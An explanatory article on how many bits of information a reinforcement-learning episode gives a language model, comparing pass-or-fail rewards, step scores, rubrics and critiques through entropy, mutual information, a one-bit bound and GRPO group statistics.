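# How many bits does a training episode deliver? Outcome rewards, step scores, rubrics and written critiques compared

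## What does it mean to say that a training episode delivers bits?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, receives feedback, and changes so that attempts which scored well become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Between the two, they often use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict every token of example responses. Much of recent models' skill at mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning.

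Researchers often say that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens in one attempt and get back a single pass or fail, which is about one bit. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the one-bit figure to argue that reinforcement learning needs very few trainable weights. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares less than one bit per 10,000-token attempt with roughly three bits per token late in pre-training. A number of bits is precise only once someone has specified what the bits are about. People also use the word for the size of a message, the contents of the weights and, loosely, how much the model improved.

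### Policies, episodes and feedback

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. An *episode* is one attempt, from the prompt to the end of the response, together with the feedback on it. The *transcript* is the text the policy wrote. On a mathematics problem, for example, the policy might write 10,000 tokens of working and a final answer. A program then compares the answer with a stored key and gives a score of 1 or 0. This score is an *outcome reward*, which is one number for the whole episode. The *pass rate* is the probability that the current policy scores 1 on that problem.

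Outcome rewards are hard to cheat when the checking program is sound, but, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, they give no direct information about which steps of the reasoning helped. A *step score*, or process reward, grades one step of the transcript. The grader is usually another trained model, with its own errors and biases. Many tasks have no answer key, so trainers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge applies to the response one by one. In *Autorubric* (2026), the researchers trained a model on prompts with an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each, using a second language model as the judge. A *critique* is free text about what is wrong or right with a response. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) compares two pieces of feedback on a guess about a coin. One is only "miss", and the other adds that the guess was too optimistic and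 the coin seems to favour tails.

To turn a score into a change in the model, most of this work uses a *policy gradient*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives its general shape, which for a whole response reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy answers prompt x with response y. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. A is the *advantage*, which is how much better the response scored than some baseline. The update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

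The baseline is often the average score of a *group*, which is several responses that the policy wrote to the same prompt. Suppose four responses to one problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token in the successful response is then reinforced with the same advantage, including any mistakes.

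Supervised training works differently, and *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, illustrates how. Suppose a model given the words "The sky is" assigns "blue" a probability of 0.001%. In supervised training, the data contains the word "blue", and the update directly makes it more likely. An outcome to which the model gave probability p provides −log₂ p bits, so "blue" provides 16.6. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a word itself. If it tries "halcyon" and then "serendipity", each failure removes one candidate from a vocabulary of around 100,000.

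### Guessing a four-bit code

We can count bits exactly in a small game. Somebody picks a secret four-digit binary code at random, such as 1011, and a learner tries to find it.

*Entropy* is the average number of bits needed to report an uncertain outcome. For an outcome X that takes each value x with probability p(x),

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

With sixteen equally likely codes, this comes to 4 bits. The figure measures the learner's uncertainty, not a property of the code. A learner who knew that the picker chooses 0000 half the time, and chooses evenly among the other fifteen codes the rest of the time, would start with only 2.95 bits of uncertainty.

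Now the learner guesses 0110 and hears "right" or "wrong". "Right" leaves nothing uncertain. "Wrong" leaves fifteen codes, or log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits. "Wrong" comes up fifteen times in sixteen, so the average uncertainty left over is 3.66 bits. This average is the *conditional entropy* of the code given the feedback. *Mutual information* is the drop from one to the other:

$$I(\text{code};\text{feedback}) = H(\text{code}) - H(\text{code}\mid\text{feedback}) = 4 - 3.66 = 0.34 \text{ bits}$$

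Mutual information is symmetric, so we can get the same number by calculating how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the feedback. Anyone who knows both the code and the guess can predict the feedback with certainty, so the reduction is the full entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability 1/16. This entropy is usually written h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), and h(1/16) is about 0.34 bits. The shortcut works whenever the secret and the guess together determine the feedback.

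A more detailed reply can carry more bits than "right or wrong". If the learner is told how many digits are correct, the replies zero to four fit 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 of the sixteen codes, and the entropy is 2.03 bits. The most common reply, "two", still leaves six possible codes. "Zero" identifies the code just as "four" does, since the learner can flip every digit. If each digit is marked right or wrong, the learner can flip the wrong ones and recover the full code, so the marks carry 4 bits. The sentence "The secret code is 1011." also carries 4 bits. So does a full page that explains binary notation and states the code twice, because the learner had only 4 bits of uncertainty to begin with. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) analyses the same kind of game and finds that "right or wrong" delivers h(1/V) bits when there are V equally likely symbols, and that marking each of T binary digits delivers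 T bits. Its simulations agree with both formulas.

The four marks determine the number of correct digits, and that number determines whether the guess was right. The information about the code shrinks at each step, from 4 bits to 2.03 to 0.34, and the four marks cannot be recovered from the word "wrong" alone. This is an instance of the *data-processing inequality*, the rule that processing a message cannot add information about its source.

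Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that trainers commonly add up the points for the rubric criteria that a response meets. Different patterns of verdicts can then produce the same reward, so the information that distinguished them is similarly lost before the update begins. The one-bit limit on pass-or-fail rewards rests on the same inequality. A policy-gradient update has one number for every trainable weight, but only the score comes from outside the policy.

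### Five different quantities

"Bits per episode" could mean the length of the feedback message, its entropy given the transcript, its mutual information with the thing to be learned, or the number of bits stored in the weights. People often infer a fifth quantity, the gain in performance, from the others. In the code game, the guess corresponds to the transcript, and a perfect learner with a good memory would get the following.

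| Feedback on one guess | Length in binary digits | Entropy given the guess | Mutual information with the code | Chance that the next guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6% |
| Toss of a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6% |
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 12.5% |
| Number of correct digits | 3 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 31% |
| Mark for each digit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Sentence stating the code | 192 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
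| The same, in one of eight wordings picked at random | about 200 | 7 | 4 | 100% |

The length column is the least informative. The sentence takes 192 binary digits as plain text, at eight per character, but its content needs only 4. Numbers can also take up more digits than their content needs. Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, observes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number has a theoretical ceiling of 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

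Entropy given the transcript measures how unpredictable the message is to someone who has already read what the policy wrote. It is an upper limit on the information the message can carry about anything else. *STRIDE* (2026) writes this as I(R; Z) ≤ H(R), where R is the reward and Z is the guidance a perfect teacher would give. The actual information can be far below this limit. The coin toss has three times the entropy of an honest "right or wrong" but carries no information about the code. Picking among eight wordings adds 3 bits of entropy, but only about the wording. An erratic judge also adds entropy that carries no useful information.

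"Bits delivered" should mean the mutual information between the feedback and the *target*, the unknown thing that the model is supposed to learn from the feedback.

A learner may not keep all the information it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) model an agent with a limited memory of what it has learned about its environment. They define information gain as the fall in uncertainty about the target given the contents of that memory. This gain cannot exceed the information the observations revealed, and it can be much smaller. For a language model, the memory is the weights, or sometimes only an *adapter*, a small set of trainable parameters added to a frozen model. The adapter's *capacity* limits how many bits it can store. The training rule also loses information. A perfect reasoner told that 0110 is wrong would rule it out, but a policy-gradient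 step only makes 0110 somewhat less likely, so the policy may well guess it again.

A bit of information does not improve performance by a fixed amount. Suppose a learner is guessing a four-digit binary code. Being told "right or wrong" after a guess delivers 0.34 bits on average and doubles the learner's average chance on the next guess, from 1/16 to 1/8. Revealing the first digit instead delivers one bit, about three times as much, but also raises the chance to 1/8. If the learner already knows three digits, revealing the fourth also delivers one bit, but raises the chance from 50% to 100%.

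The relation is even looser with real models. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints (saved stages) of the open model OLMo-2 with randomly assigned rewards, which they prove have zero mutual information with the correctness of the response. One checkpoint nonetheless gained an average of 26.8 percentage points on synthetic arithmetic problems, from 13.5%. This gain depended heavily on chance, as most of it came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across the twelve checkpoints from the same phase of training, the mean effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain.

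Mao and colleagues also gave two checkpoints identical transcripts and identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the transcripts, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the messages were the same, the difference must come from the learners. In cases like these, we can't infer the number of bits delivered from the size of the improvement.

### Bits about what?

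In the code game the target was the whole code. With a different target, the same messages can carry different amounts of information. If the lock checks only the first digit, the four marks carry 1 bit about the target and "right or wrong" carries 0.07 bits. If the learner only wants to know whether the code is 0110, both carry 0.34 bits, which is all there is to know.

Lu and colleagues treat the choice of learning target as part of designing the agent. Fully specifying a realistic environment would take an enormous or infinite number of bits, and an agent that tried to learn them all could spend its whole life on irrelevant details. They cite the "noisy TV" study by Burda and colleagues, in which complex but irrelevant patterns distracted a curious agent and delayed useful learning. They also quote Howard's 1966 remark that if losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale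 steak for supper are equally probable, the news of either carries the same information.

Their remedy is a *learning target*, something that the agent tries to learn in place of the whole environment. A good one takes a modest number of bits to identify, and an agent that knows it can act nearly as well as the best possible policy. (The shortfall from the best policy is called regret.)

In one of their examples, an agent chooses among many slot machines. Naming the best of a million machines takes up to 20 bits. The agent could instead aim for the first machine on the list that pays within a small margin of the best. If one machine in a hundred is that good, and the machines' payouts are independent of one another, the entropy of this target is at most about 8 bits by their bound, however many machines there are. The agent would give up as much as that small margin on every play.

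People who count bits for language models measure information about different targets. For Thinking Machines, the target is the unknown reward function, meaning which of the possible scoring rules is in force. In *sft v rl* it is the correct final symbol, and in *STRIDE* it is ideal guidance on the reasoning steps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is also about a true reward function, but it considers how many bits a designer must convey about that function before an agent will behave safely, and argues that the number is impractically large.

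Bit totals for different targets can't be meaningfully added or compared. A bit about the phrasing of a web page is the same amount of information as a bit about whether a program works, but the two are not equally useful. Ord makes this point about his own comparison, noting that a model in pre-training also learns from the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards, which is worth very little to its users. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) goes further and treats most of the bits in pre-training as noise for success at a particular task.

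The secret code in the code game was random, so the learner could find out about it only from feedback. A well-posed mathematics problem X, however, determines its answer Y, so H(Y | X) = 0, as Mao and colleagues write. On strict accounting, then, telling the policy about the answer delivers no bits, even though the policy lacks the ability to work it out.

The usual solution is to treat the answer as uncertain to the extent that the policy is unsure of it. *bits per sample* does this by using the pass rate as the policy's prior probability of the correct answer. This convention is sensible, and counting bits requires something like it, but it weakens the guarantees. Mao and colleagues point to predictive V-information, a measure built for such cases, which counts only the information that a restricted family of predictors can use. Unlike mutual information, it can grow through computation,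 so the data-processing inequality does not hold for it. For example, a policy can get closer to the answer to a mathematics problem by working longer without outside feedback, but it cannot get closer to a random code this way.

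## How many bits does a pass-or-fail reward carry?

In September 2025, Thinking Machines wrote that supervised learning provides O(number of tokens) bits per episode, while policy-gradient methods provide only O(1), an amount that does not grow with the length of the episode. The post started a public argument among machine-learning researchers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora debated whether a gradient with a huge number of coordinates could carry so little information. Rishabh Agarwal objected that a success the model almost never achieves must carry more information than a routine one. Susan Zhang replied that the limit comes from using a single pass-or-fail score, not from reinforcement learning itself.

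A pass-or-fail reward provably adds at most one bit of information about the target per episode. It adds the full bit only if the model succeeds in half of its episodes and cannot predict which ones.

### The proof

Let S be the target, τ the transcript, R the reward (0 or 1) and G the update the trainer makes to the weights. We take the prompt and the current weights θ as given. The trainer calculates G from τ and R.

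The proof assumes only that the transcript τ is independent of S given the weights θ and the prompt. The policy has no access to the answer key while it writes, so the transcript depends only on the weights, the prompt and random sampling.

1. Processing cannot add information about the target, so I(G; S) ≤ I(τ, R; S).
2. The chain rule for mutual information splits the right-hand side into what the transcript carries and what the reward adds to it: I(τ, R; S) = I(τ; S) + I(R; S | τ).
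3. By the assumption, I(τ; S) = 0.
4. By definition, I(R; S | τ) = H(R | τ) − H(R | τ, S). Entropy is never negative, so this is at most H(R | τ).
5. Reading the transcript cannot increase the average uncertainty about the reward, so H(R | τ) ≤ H(R). With a pass rate of p, H(R) = h(p), and a two-valued outcome never has an entropy above one bit.

Together, these steps give

$$I(G;S)\;\le\;H(R\mid\tau)\;\le\;h(p)\;\le\;1\text{ bit}$$

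The argument applies to any target, such as the ideal guidance in *STRIDE*. It also supports Zhang's reply: a score with k possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ k bits, so the maximum rises with k.

Step 4 also shows how much information is lost when the checker is unreliable. If the checker is always right, H(R | τ, S) is zero and no information is lost. If it gives the wrong verdict at random one time in ten, the verdict at a 50% pass rate still has one bit of entropy, but 0.47 bits come from the checker's own randomness and only 0.53 bits are about the target.

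Earlier rewards shape the weights each episode starts with, but the proof takes those weights as given. The one-bit limit therefore applies to every episode, and a run of N episodes can deliver at most N bits. Thinking Machines applied this limit to its own experiment, in which 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each would deliver 320,000 bits if every attempt delivered a full bit.

The independence assumption fails when the policy observes something new during the episode. A coding agent runs tests, reads error messages and looks things up, and the results depend on the facts it is supposed to learn. I(τ; S) is then above zero, and the update may carry more than one bit. The reward's contribution, I(R; S | τ), still cannot exceed one bit. An agent that reads a long error log may well learn more from the log than from the final reward. However, a policy gradient that reinforces only the agent's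 own tokens conveys the log's information only to the extent that the log influenced what the agent wrote next.

### Why a long gradient adds no bits

The update to a model with 8 billion weights is a list of 8 billion numbers, which takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 binary digits each. It seems odd that an update this large could carry only one bit of information.

Once the policy has finished writing, the trainer has both θ and τ, so it can calculate the whole gradient term, ∇ log π(τ), before the checker runs. If it uses a baseline fixed in advance, it can also prepare two complete updates of 16 gigabytes each, one for a pass and one for a fail. The checker's verdict then determines which update is applied, and someone who already knows θ and τ needs one binary digit to learn which.

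The update is far less predictable to someone who has not seen the transcript, because sampling thousands of tokens involves thousands of random choices. This entropy is uncertainty about which response the policy wrote, like the uncertainty about wording in the code game.

One bit can settle several questions at once. In an example from *Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026), a learner must predict the answers to two yes-or-no questions and knows only that the answers differ. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so the separate uncertainties add up to 2 bits, but hearing one answer settles both. Chernowitz calls the ratio of uncertainty cleared to information received *leverage*, and here it is 2. The one-bit bound still holds because mutual information measures uncertainty about the two answers jointly. The learner had only two possibilities to choose between (yes-no and no-yes),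 which is one bit. In the same way, a verdict on one problem can improve a model's performance on many related problems without carrying more than one bit.

### Pass rates far from one half

The entropy h(p) falls quickly as success becomes rare. The table also gives the *surprisal* of each outcome, which is −log₂ of its probability. The entropy is the average surprisal.

| Pass rate | Surprisal of a success (bits) | Surprisal of a failure (bits) | Average, h(p) (bits) | Episodes needed per bit, at best |
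|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 0.0000014 | 0.00002 | 47,000 |

The function is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time also delivers 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord points out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay that this could make it harder to raise reliability above 99%, as many practical uses require.

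A toy experiment shows why "one bit" is a poor estimate at low pass rates. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes small neural networks that had to memorise one value out of N. With N = 100, supervised training took 2 episodes and pass-or-fail training took 129, a ratio of about 65. A supervised example carries 6.6 bits, and the reward for a first guess has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, which predicts a ratio of 82. The post instead counts each reward as 1 bit, which predicts a ratio of 6.6, much further from the measured one.

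The networks also failed to use most of the information they received. To find one value in a hundred, a learner that remembered every failure would need about 50 guesses on average, and one that forgot them all would need 100. The networks took 129. They took 19 guesses with N = 10 and 599 with N = 500, again more than a learner with no memory would need to find the value once. The post also describes trying the experiment on a language model, but only 3 of 120 runs converged, so the result applies only to small networks.

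*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the pass rate matters. The researchers steered training towards a 50% pass rate. They sampled eight attempts at each task. If only one or two succeeded, the model made further attempts starting partway through a successful one. If six or seven succeeded, it started partway through a failed one. They trained the model only on the newly written continuations. On software-repair tasks, this method reached roughly the best score of ordinary training 2.01 times as fast with a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.55 times as fast with a 32-billion-parameter one. A small part of the speedup came from not rewriting the replayed portions.

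Because h(p) is symmetric, very easy tasks should be as wasteful as very hard ones, and one of their comparisons fits this. On mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model needed 211 steps to reach its peak training score with the ordinary method, 186 when the researchers gave it a head start on hard problems only, and 110 when they also handicapped it on easy ones. The experiment cannot show that entropy is the reason, because Zhu and colleagues prove that three other measures of the training signal also peak at a 50% pass rate. One is the number of pairs that contain a success and a failure.

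### One success in a million

Agarwal objected that a bit confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than a bit confirming a one-in-ten solution. The surprisal column supports his point, since the rare success carries 19.9 bits and the common one 3.3. This is consistent with the one-bit bound, which applies to the average episode. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts fails 999,999 times for each success on average, and those failures carry about 1.4 bits in total. A million episodes therefore deliver about 21 bits, nearly all of them from the one success.

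Whether a rarer success also changes the weights more depends on the training rule. If the baseline is the pass rate, a one-in-ten success has an advantage of 0.9 and a one-in-a-million success has an advantage of 0.999999, which is hardly different. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would raise these advantages to 3 and 1,000 if the trainer knew the true pass rates. In practice, the trainer estimates the pass rate from a group of attempts, so a lone success among 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9, whether the true pass rate is one in sixteen or one in a million.

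Ahmad Beirami argued that supervised examples have an advantage because someone else has already done the search. Suppose a human expert supplies a correct solution that the policy would have found with probability α. If the goal is to learn which responses count as correct, that example provides log₂(1/α) bits, or about 20 for a one-in-a-million solution. The policy could find such a solution itself and then use it for supervised fine-tuning, but it would need about a million attempts, so the information per attempt would be far below one bit. Neither amount depends on the number of tokens in the solution, so Beirami rejected the contrast between O(1) and O(number of tokens).

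That conclusion depends on what the model should learn. Imitating every token of an expert's solution also teaches the expert's phrasing and layout, and if those are part of the goal, the number of tokens matters again.

### Patel's curves and their correction

Confusing surprisal with its average also caused an error in a widely read comparison. Dwarkesh Patel expressed training efficiency as samples per unit of computation times bits per sample. He then plotted bits per sample against the pass rate p, using −log₂ p for supervised learning and h(p) for reinforcement learning. The curves cross at p = 0.5, and above that point reinforcement learning seemed to deliver more. At p = 0.9, the formulas give 0.47 bits for reinforcement learning and 0.15 for supervised learning.

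Commenters pointed out that this is impossible, because anyone who knows the right answer and the model's guess can work out whether the guess was right. The verdict therefore cannot carry more information than the answer. The two curves measure different things, since −log₂ p is the surprisal of one particular label and h(p) is the average surprisal over both possible verdicts.

A fair comparison averages both. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these are accurate. Being shown the correct label delivers, on average,

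$$0.5(1)+0.3(1.74)+0.2(2.32)=1.49\text{ bits}$$

In reinforcement learning, the model first samples a guess from the same probabilities and then hears "right" or "wrong". The reply delivers h(0.5), h(0.3) or h(0.2) bits, depending on the guess, for an average of

$$0.5(1)+0.3(0.88)+0.2(0.72)=0.91\text{ bits}$$

The label carries more information than the verdict only when the guess is wrong. The label then identifies the answer, while the verdict only rules out one candidate. If there are just two possible answers, ruling out one identifies the other, so the label and the verdict carry the same amount of information at every pass rate.

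Commenters also pointed out that Patel had counted the rarity of successes twice. He had noted that an untrained model would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of producing the right token at least once, and had treated this as a penalty on top of the low h(p), which is low because successes are so rare. Patel rewrote the passage to make a point about variance instead: at low pass rates, most batches contain almost no signal and an occasional batch produces a sudden large update.

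Patel's most striking graph used a logarithmic scale for the pass rate, on which reinforcement learning is competitive only in a thin slice at the far right. He justified the scale by arguing that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. Some commenters replied that scaling laws describe losses or error rates. On a logarithmic scale of the error rate, pass rates from 90% to 100% would take up more of the axis, and the slice would no longer be thin.

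The corrections don't change Patel's conclusion about weak models. For a model that assigns equal probability to each of 100,000 possible next tokens, the label delivers 16.6 bits, while a pass-or-fail reward for one guess delivers 0.0002 bits.

### What the model can already tell

The pass rate gives only an upper limit, because the proof contains a smaller quantity, H(R | τ), the uncertainty about the reward that remains after reading the transcript. If a response breaks off before reaching an answer, the transcript already shows that it failed, so the score of 0 adds no information. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for a model's confidence, which should match the probability that the policy solves the prompt before the model starts thinking, and the probability that this particular answer is correct afterwards.

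Suppose a policy passes half the time and judges its own answers with 90% accuracy, whether they are right or wrong. The chance of a pass is then 0.9 when it judges an answer right and 0.1 when it judges it wrong. Either way, h(0.9) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reward delivers 0.47 bits instead of 1. The accuracy figure means little without the pass rate. If the policy passes 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer is also 90% accurate but removes no uncertainty.

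A predictable reward may still be useful in training. If a policy submits an answer that it can already identify as wrong, the failing reward adds little information, but an update that makes the answer less likely can still improve the policy's behaviour.

Researchers often measure how well a model judges its own answers with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, Finlay and colleagues measured 0.64 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.61 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Training that rewarded accurate confidence raised these to 0.81 and 0.80. Ordinary training on correctness alone gave 0.50 and 0.53, close to guessing.

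The squared error of the confidences gives a rough estimate in bits, which the AUROC does not give directly. The smaller model answered 78% of the problems correctly after the confidence training, so someone who knew only this figure would have 0.76 bits of uncertainty about each reward. The mean squared error of its confidences was 0.13, which would leave between 0.5 and 0.6 bits if they were well calibrated. Some of this reduction must come from recognising which problems are hard, which doesn't require reading the transcript.

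For longer tasks, the transcript seems to help less. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of the time estimate their own success on 100 software tasks. Before any attempt, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5. After the models reviewed the finished code, it was slightly lower, at 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, though the differences are within the margin of error. An ideal judge could not do worse with more information, so if the decline is real, the models were misreading the evidence. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassured them.

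Models can also try to predict success before they start, in effect estimating their own pass rate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested on 1,140 Python tasks was overconfident, though most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would solve a mathematics problem at least once in five tries. Its predictions were right 87.8% of the time. A differently trained version of the same model solved 81.8% of the problems by that standard, so always predicting success would have been right about 82% of the time.

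Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on 87 open conjectures in geometry. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% and solved nine, or 10%. Overconfidence alone does not destroy information, since anyone who knows about the bias can correct for it, and the model's estimates ranked solved conjectures above unsolved ones fairly well (AUROC 0.71). The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. But sorting the conjectures into these two groups reduces the uncertainty about each outcome only from 0.48 to 0.45 bits.

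These studies measure what models report, and a network may contain information about its own correctness that its reports leave out. Going by these reports, most models without special training fall well short of judging their own answers with 90% accuracy at a 50% pass rate. For these models, h(p) is a fair approximation of the number of bits the reward delivers.

### Bits per generated token

In his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Ord estimates the information per token by dividing the one bit among the tokens a model must generate to receive it. For pre-training, he starts with the roughly 16 bits needed to pick one token out of 100,000. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and also using the preceding text reduces it to about 3 bits for most of training.

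Ord takes response lengths for reinforcement learning from published figures. The first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. At more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, a pass-or-fail reward delivers less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that the model generates a million tokens, so the reward delivers at most a millionth of a bit per token. He puts the disadvantage relative to pre-training at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

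Ord presents these figures as upper limits, and the actual rate can be much lower. At a pass rate of 1%, a 10,000-token attempt delivers at most 0.000008 bits per token.

The figure of three bits per token for pre-training is also a ceiling, and possibly a loose one, because some of the surprise in text comes from things a model can't learn to predict. Patel's example is the prompt "Bob's favorite color is", which even a model that had learned everything about English could not reliably complete. Ord offers a rough check. GPT-4 has about 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage in its weights and trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which again comes to 3 bits per token. But this is weak support, because it counts every bit used to store the weights, whether or not training put any information there. The ratio between the two kinds of training is probably very large, but nobody has measured it.

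The number of bits per token also falls during training if responses get longer. Ord has noted that responses grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a separate model that the DeepSeek-R1 paper also describes. The ceiling on bits per token therefore fell by a factor of about 18. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts this kind of accounting and disputes only the inference that so few bits must produce little improvement.

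## How much do further attempts at the same problem add?

A typical training run samples 8 or 16 responses to each prompt and returns to the same problems in later passes through the training set. Sixteen attempts would deliver 16 bits if each delivered a full bit, but they often deliver much less because some verdicts can be predicted from others.

Let S be the target, and let R₁ to R_K be the rewards for K attempts with transcripts τ₁ to τ_K. The chain rule splits the total information into one term per attempt:

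$$I(R_1,\dots,R_K;S\mid\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K)=\sum_{i=1}^{K} I(R_i;S\mid R_1,\dots,R_{i-1},\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K)$$

Each term counts only information that the earlier verdicts did not provide, so it cannot exceed the uncertainty about R_i that remains once those verdicts are known. The sum cannot exceed H(S), because a learner cannot lose more uncertainty about the target than it started with.

Suppose a problem has a yes-or-no answer and the policy answers "yes" half the time. The first verdict reveals the correct answer and delivers one bit. The next fifteen verdicts deliver nothing, although any of them would have delivered one bit if it had come first.

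### One correct answer

Many mathematics problems have a single correct answer, and this limits what a group can deliver. Suppose the K attempts contain M distinct answers and the checker is always right. Attempts with the same answer get the same verdict, so only M verdicts can differ, and at most one of them is "right". Either the correct answer is one of the M, or it is none of them, which makes M + 1 possible results. The entropy of an outcome with M + 1 possible values is at most log₂(M + 1), so

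$$I(R_1,\dots,R_K;S\mid\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K)\;\le\;\log_2(M+1)\;\le\;\log_2(K+1)$$

This limit grows slowly with the number of attempts. Thirty-two attempts can deliver at most 5.04 bits about the answer, and only if all 32 answers differ. Thinking Machines' ceiling of 320,000 bits for 10,000 problems would fall to about 50,000 if it covered only information about the correct answers.

The actual amount can be far below even this limit. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that researchers often use as a benchmark, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Suppose all 1,000 are equally likely as far as the policy can tell, and its 16 attempts contain 12 distinct answers. The bound is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. But there is only a 1.2% chance that one of the 12 is correct, and otherwise 988 candidates remain. The group therefore delivers

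$$\log_2 1000-\frac{988}{1000}\log_2 988 = 9.966-9.829=0.14\text{ bits}$$

Reaching the bound would require the 12 answers and "none of these" to be equally likely, so the group would have a 92% chance of containing the correct answer.

The four repeated guesses deliver nothing, and the 12 distinct ones deliver little because each was so unlikely to be right. Overlap between the distinct guesses accounts for almost none of the shortfall, since 12 unrelated guesses with a one-in-a-thousand chance each would also deliver 0.14 bits in total. Repetition matters more when the policy gives one answer most of the time. If 15 of the 16 attempts give the same answer, the group delivers at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

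### Sixteen attempts at a 50% pass rate

The log₂(M + 1) limit does not apply when several responses can be correct. Suppose the policy writes sixteen different programs, and each has an independent 50% chance of passing the tests. All 65,536 patterns of passes and failures are equally likely, so the pattern has 16 bits of entropy. If the goal is to learn which programs work, the rewards deliver all 16 bits.

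The number of passes has an entropy of only 3.05 bits, because many patterns share the same count. For example, eight passes can occur in 12,870 ways. A policy gradient needs the full pattern, since it has to reinforce the responses that passed. Someone estimating the policy's pass rate needs only the count, which depends partly on luck. If they initially consider every pass rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, sixteen attempts give them about 1.5 bits of information on the pass rate.

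### Groups in which every attempt gets the same score

GRPO and similar methods lose information in another way. If every attempt in a group passes or every attempt fails, each score equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the group contributes no gradient. With independent attempts at a pass rate of p, the probability of such a unanimous group is

$$p^K+(1-p)^K$$

At a 90% pass rate, every attempt has the same outcome in 43% of groups of eight, and nearly all of those groups are all passes. At a 1% pass rate, this happens in 85% of groups of sixteen, nearly all of which are all failures.

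A group of attempts that all pass or all fail can still carry information. Eight passes in a row at a 90% pass rate have a surprisal of 1.2 bits, and sixteen different wrong answers rule out sixteen candidates. The training rule discards this information because it computes the baseline from the group's own rewards. If the baseline were fixed in advance at 0.5, eight passes would each have an advantage of 0.5, and the update would reinforce all eight responses.

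Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they move the policy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when k of K attempts pass, the GRPO update, before refinements such as clipping, is

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(K-k)}}{K}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Here s̄₊ is the average gradient term of the successful responses and s̄₋ is the average for the failures. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 for four passes, 0.33 for one pass and 0 for none.

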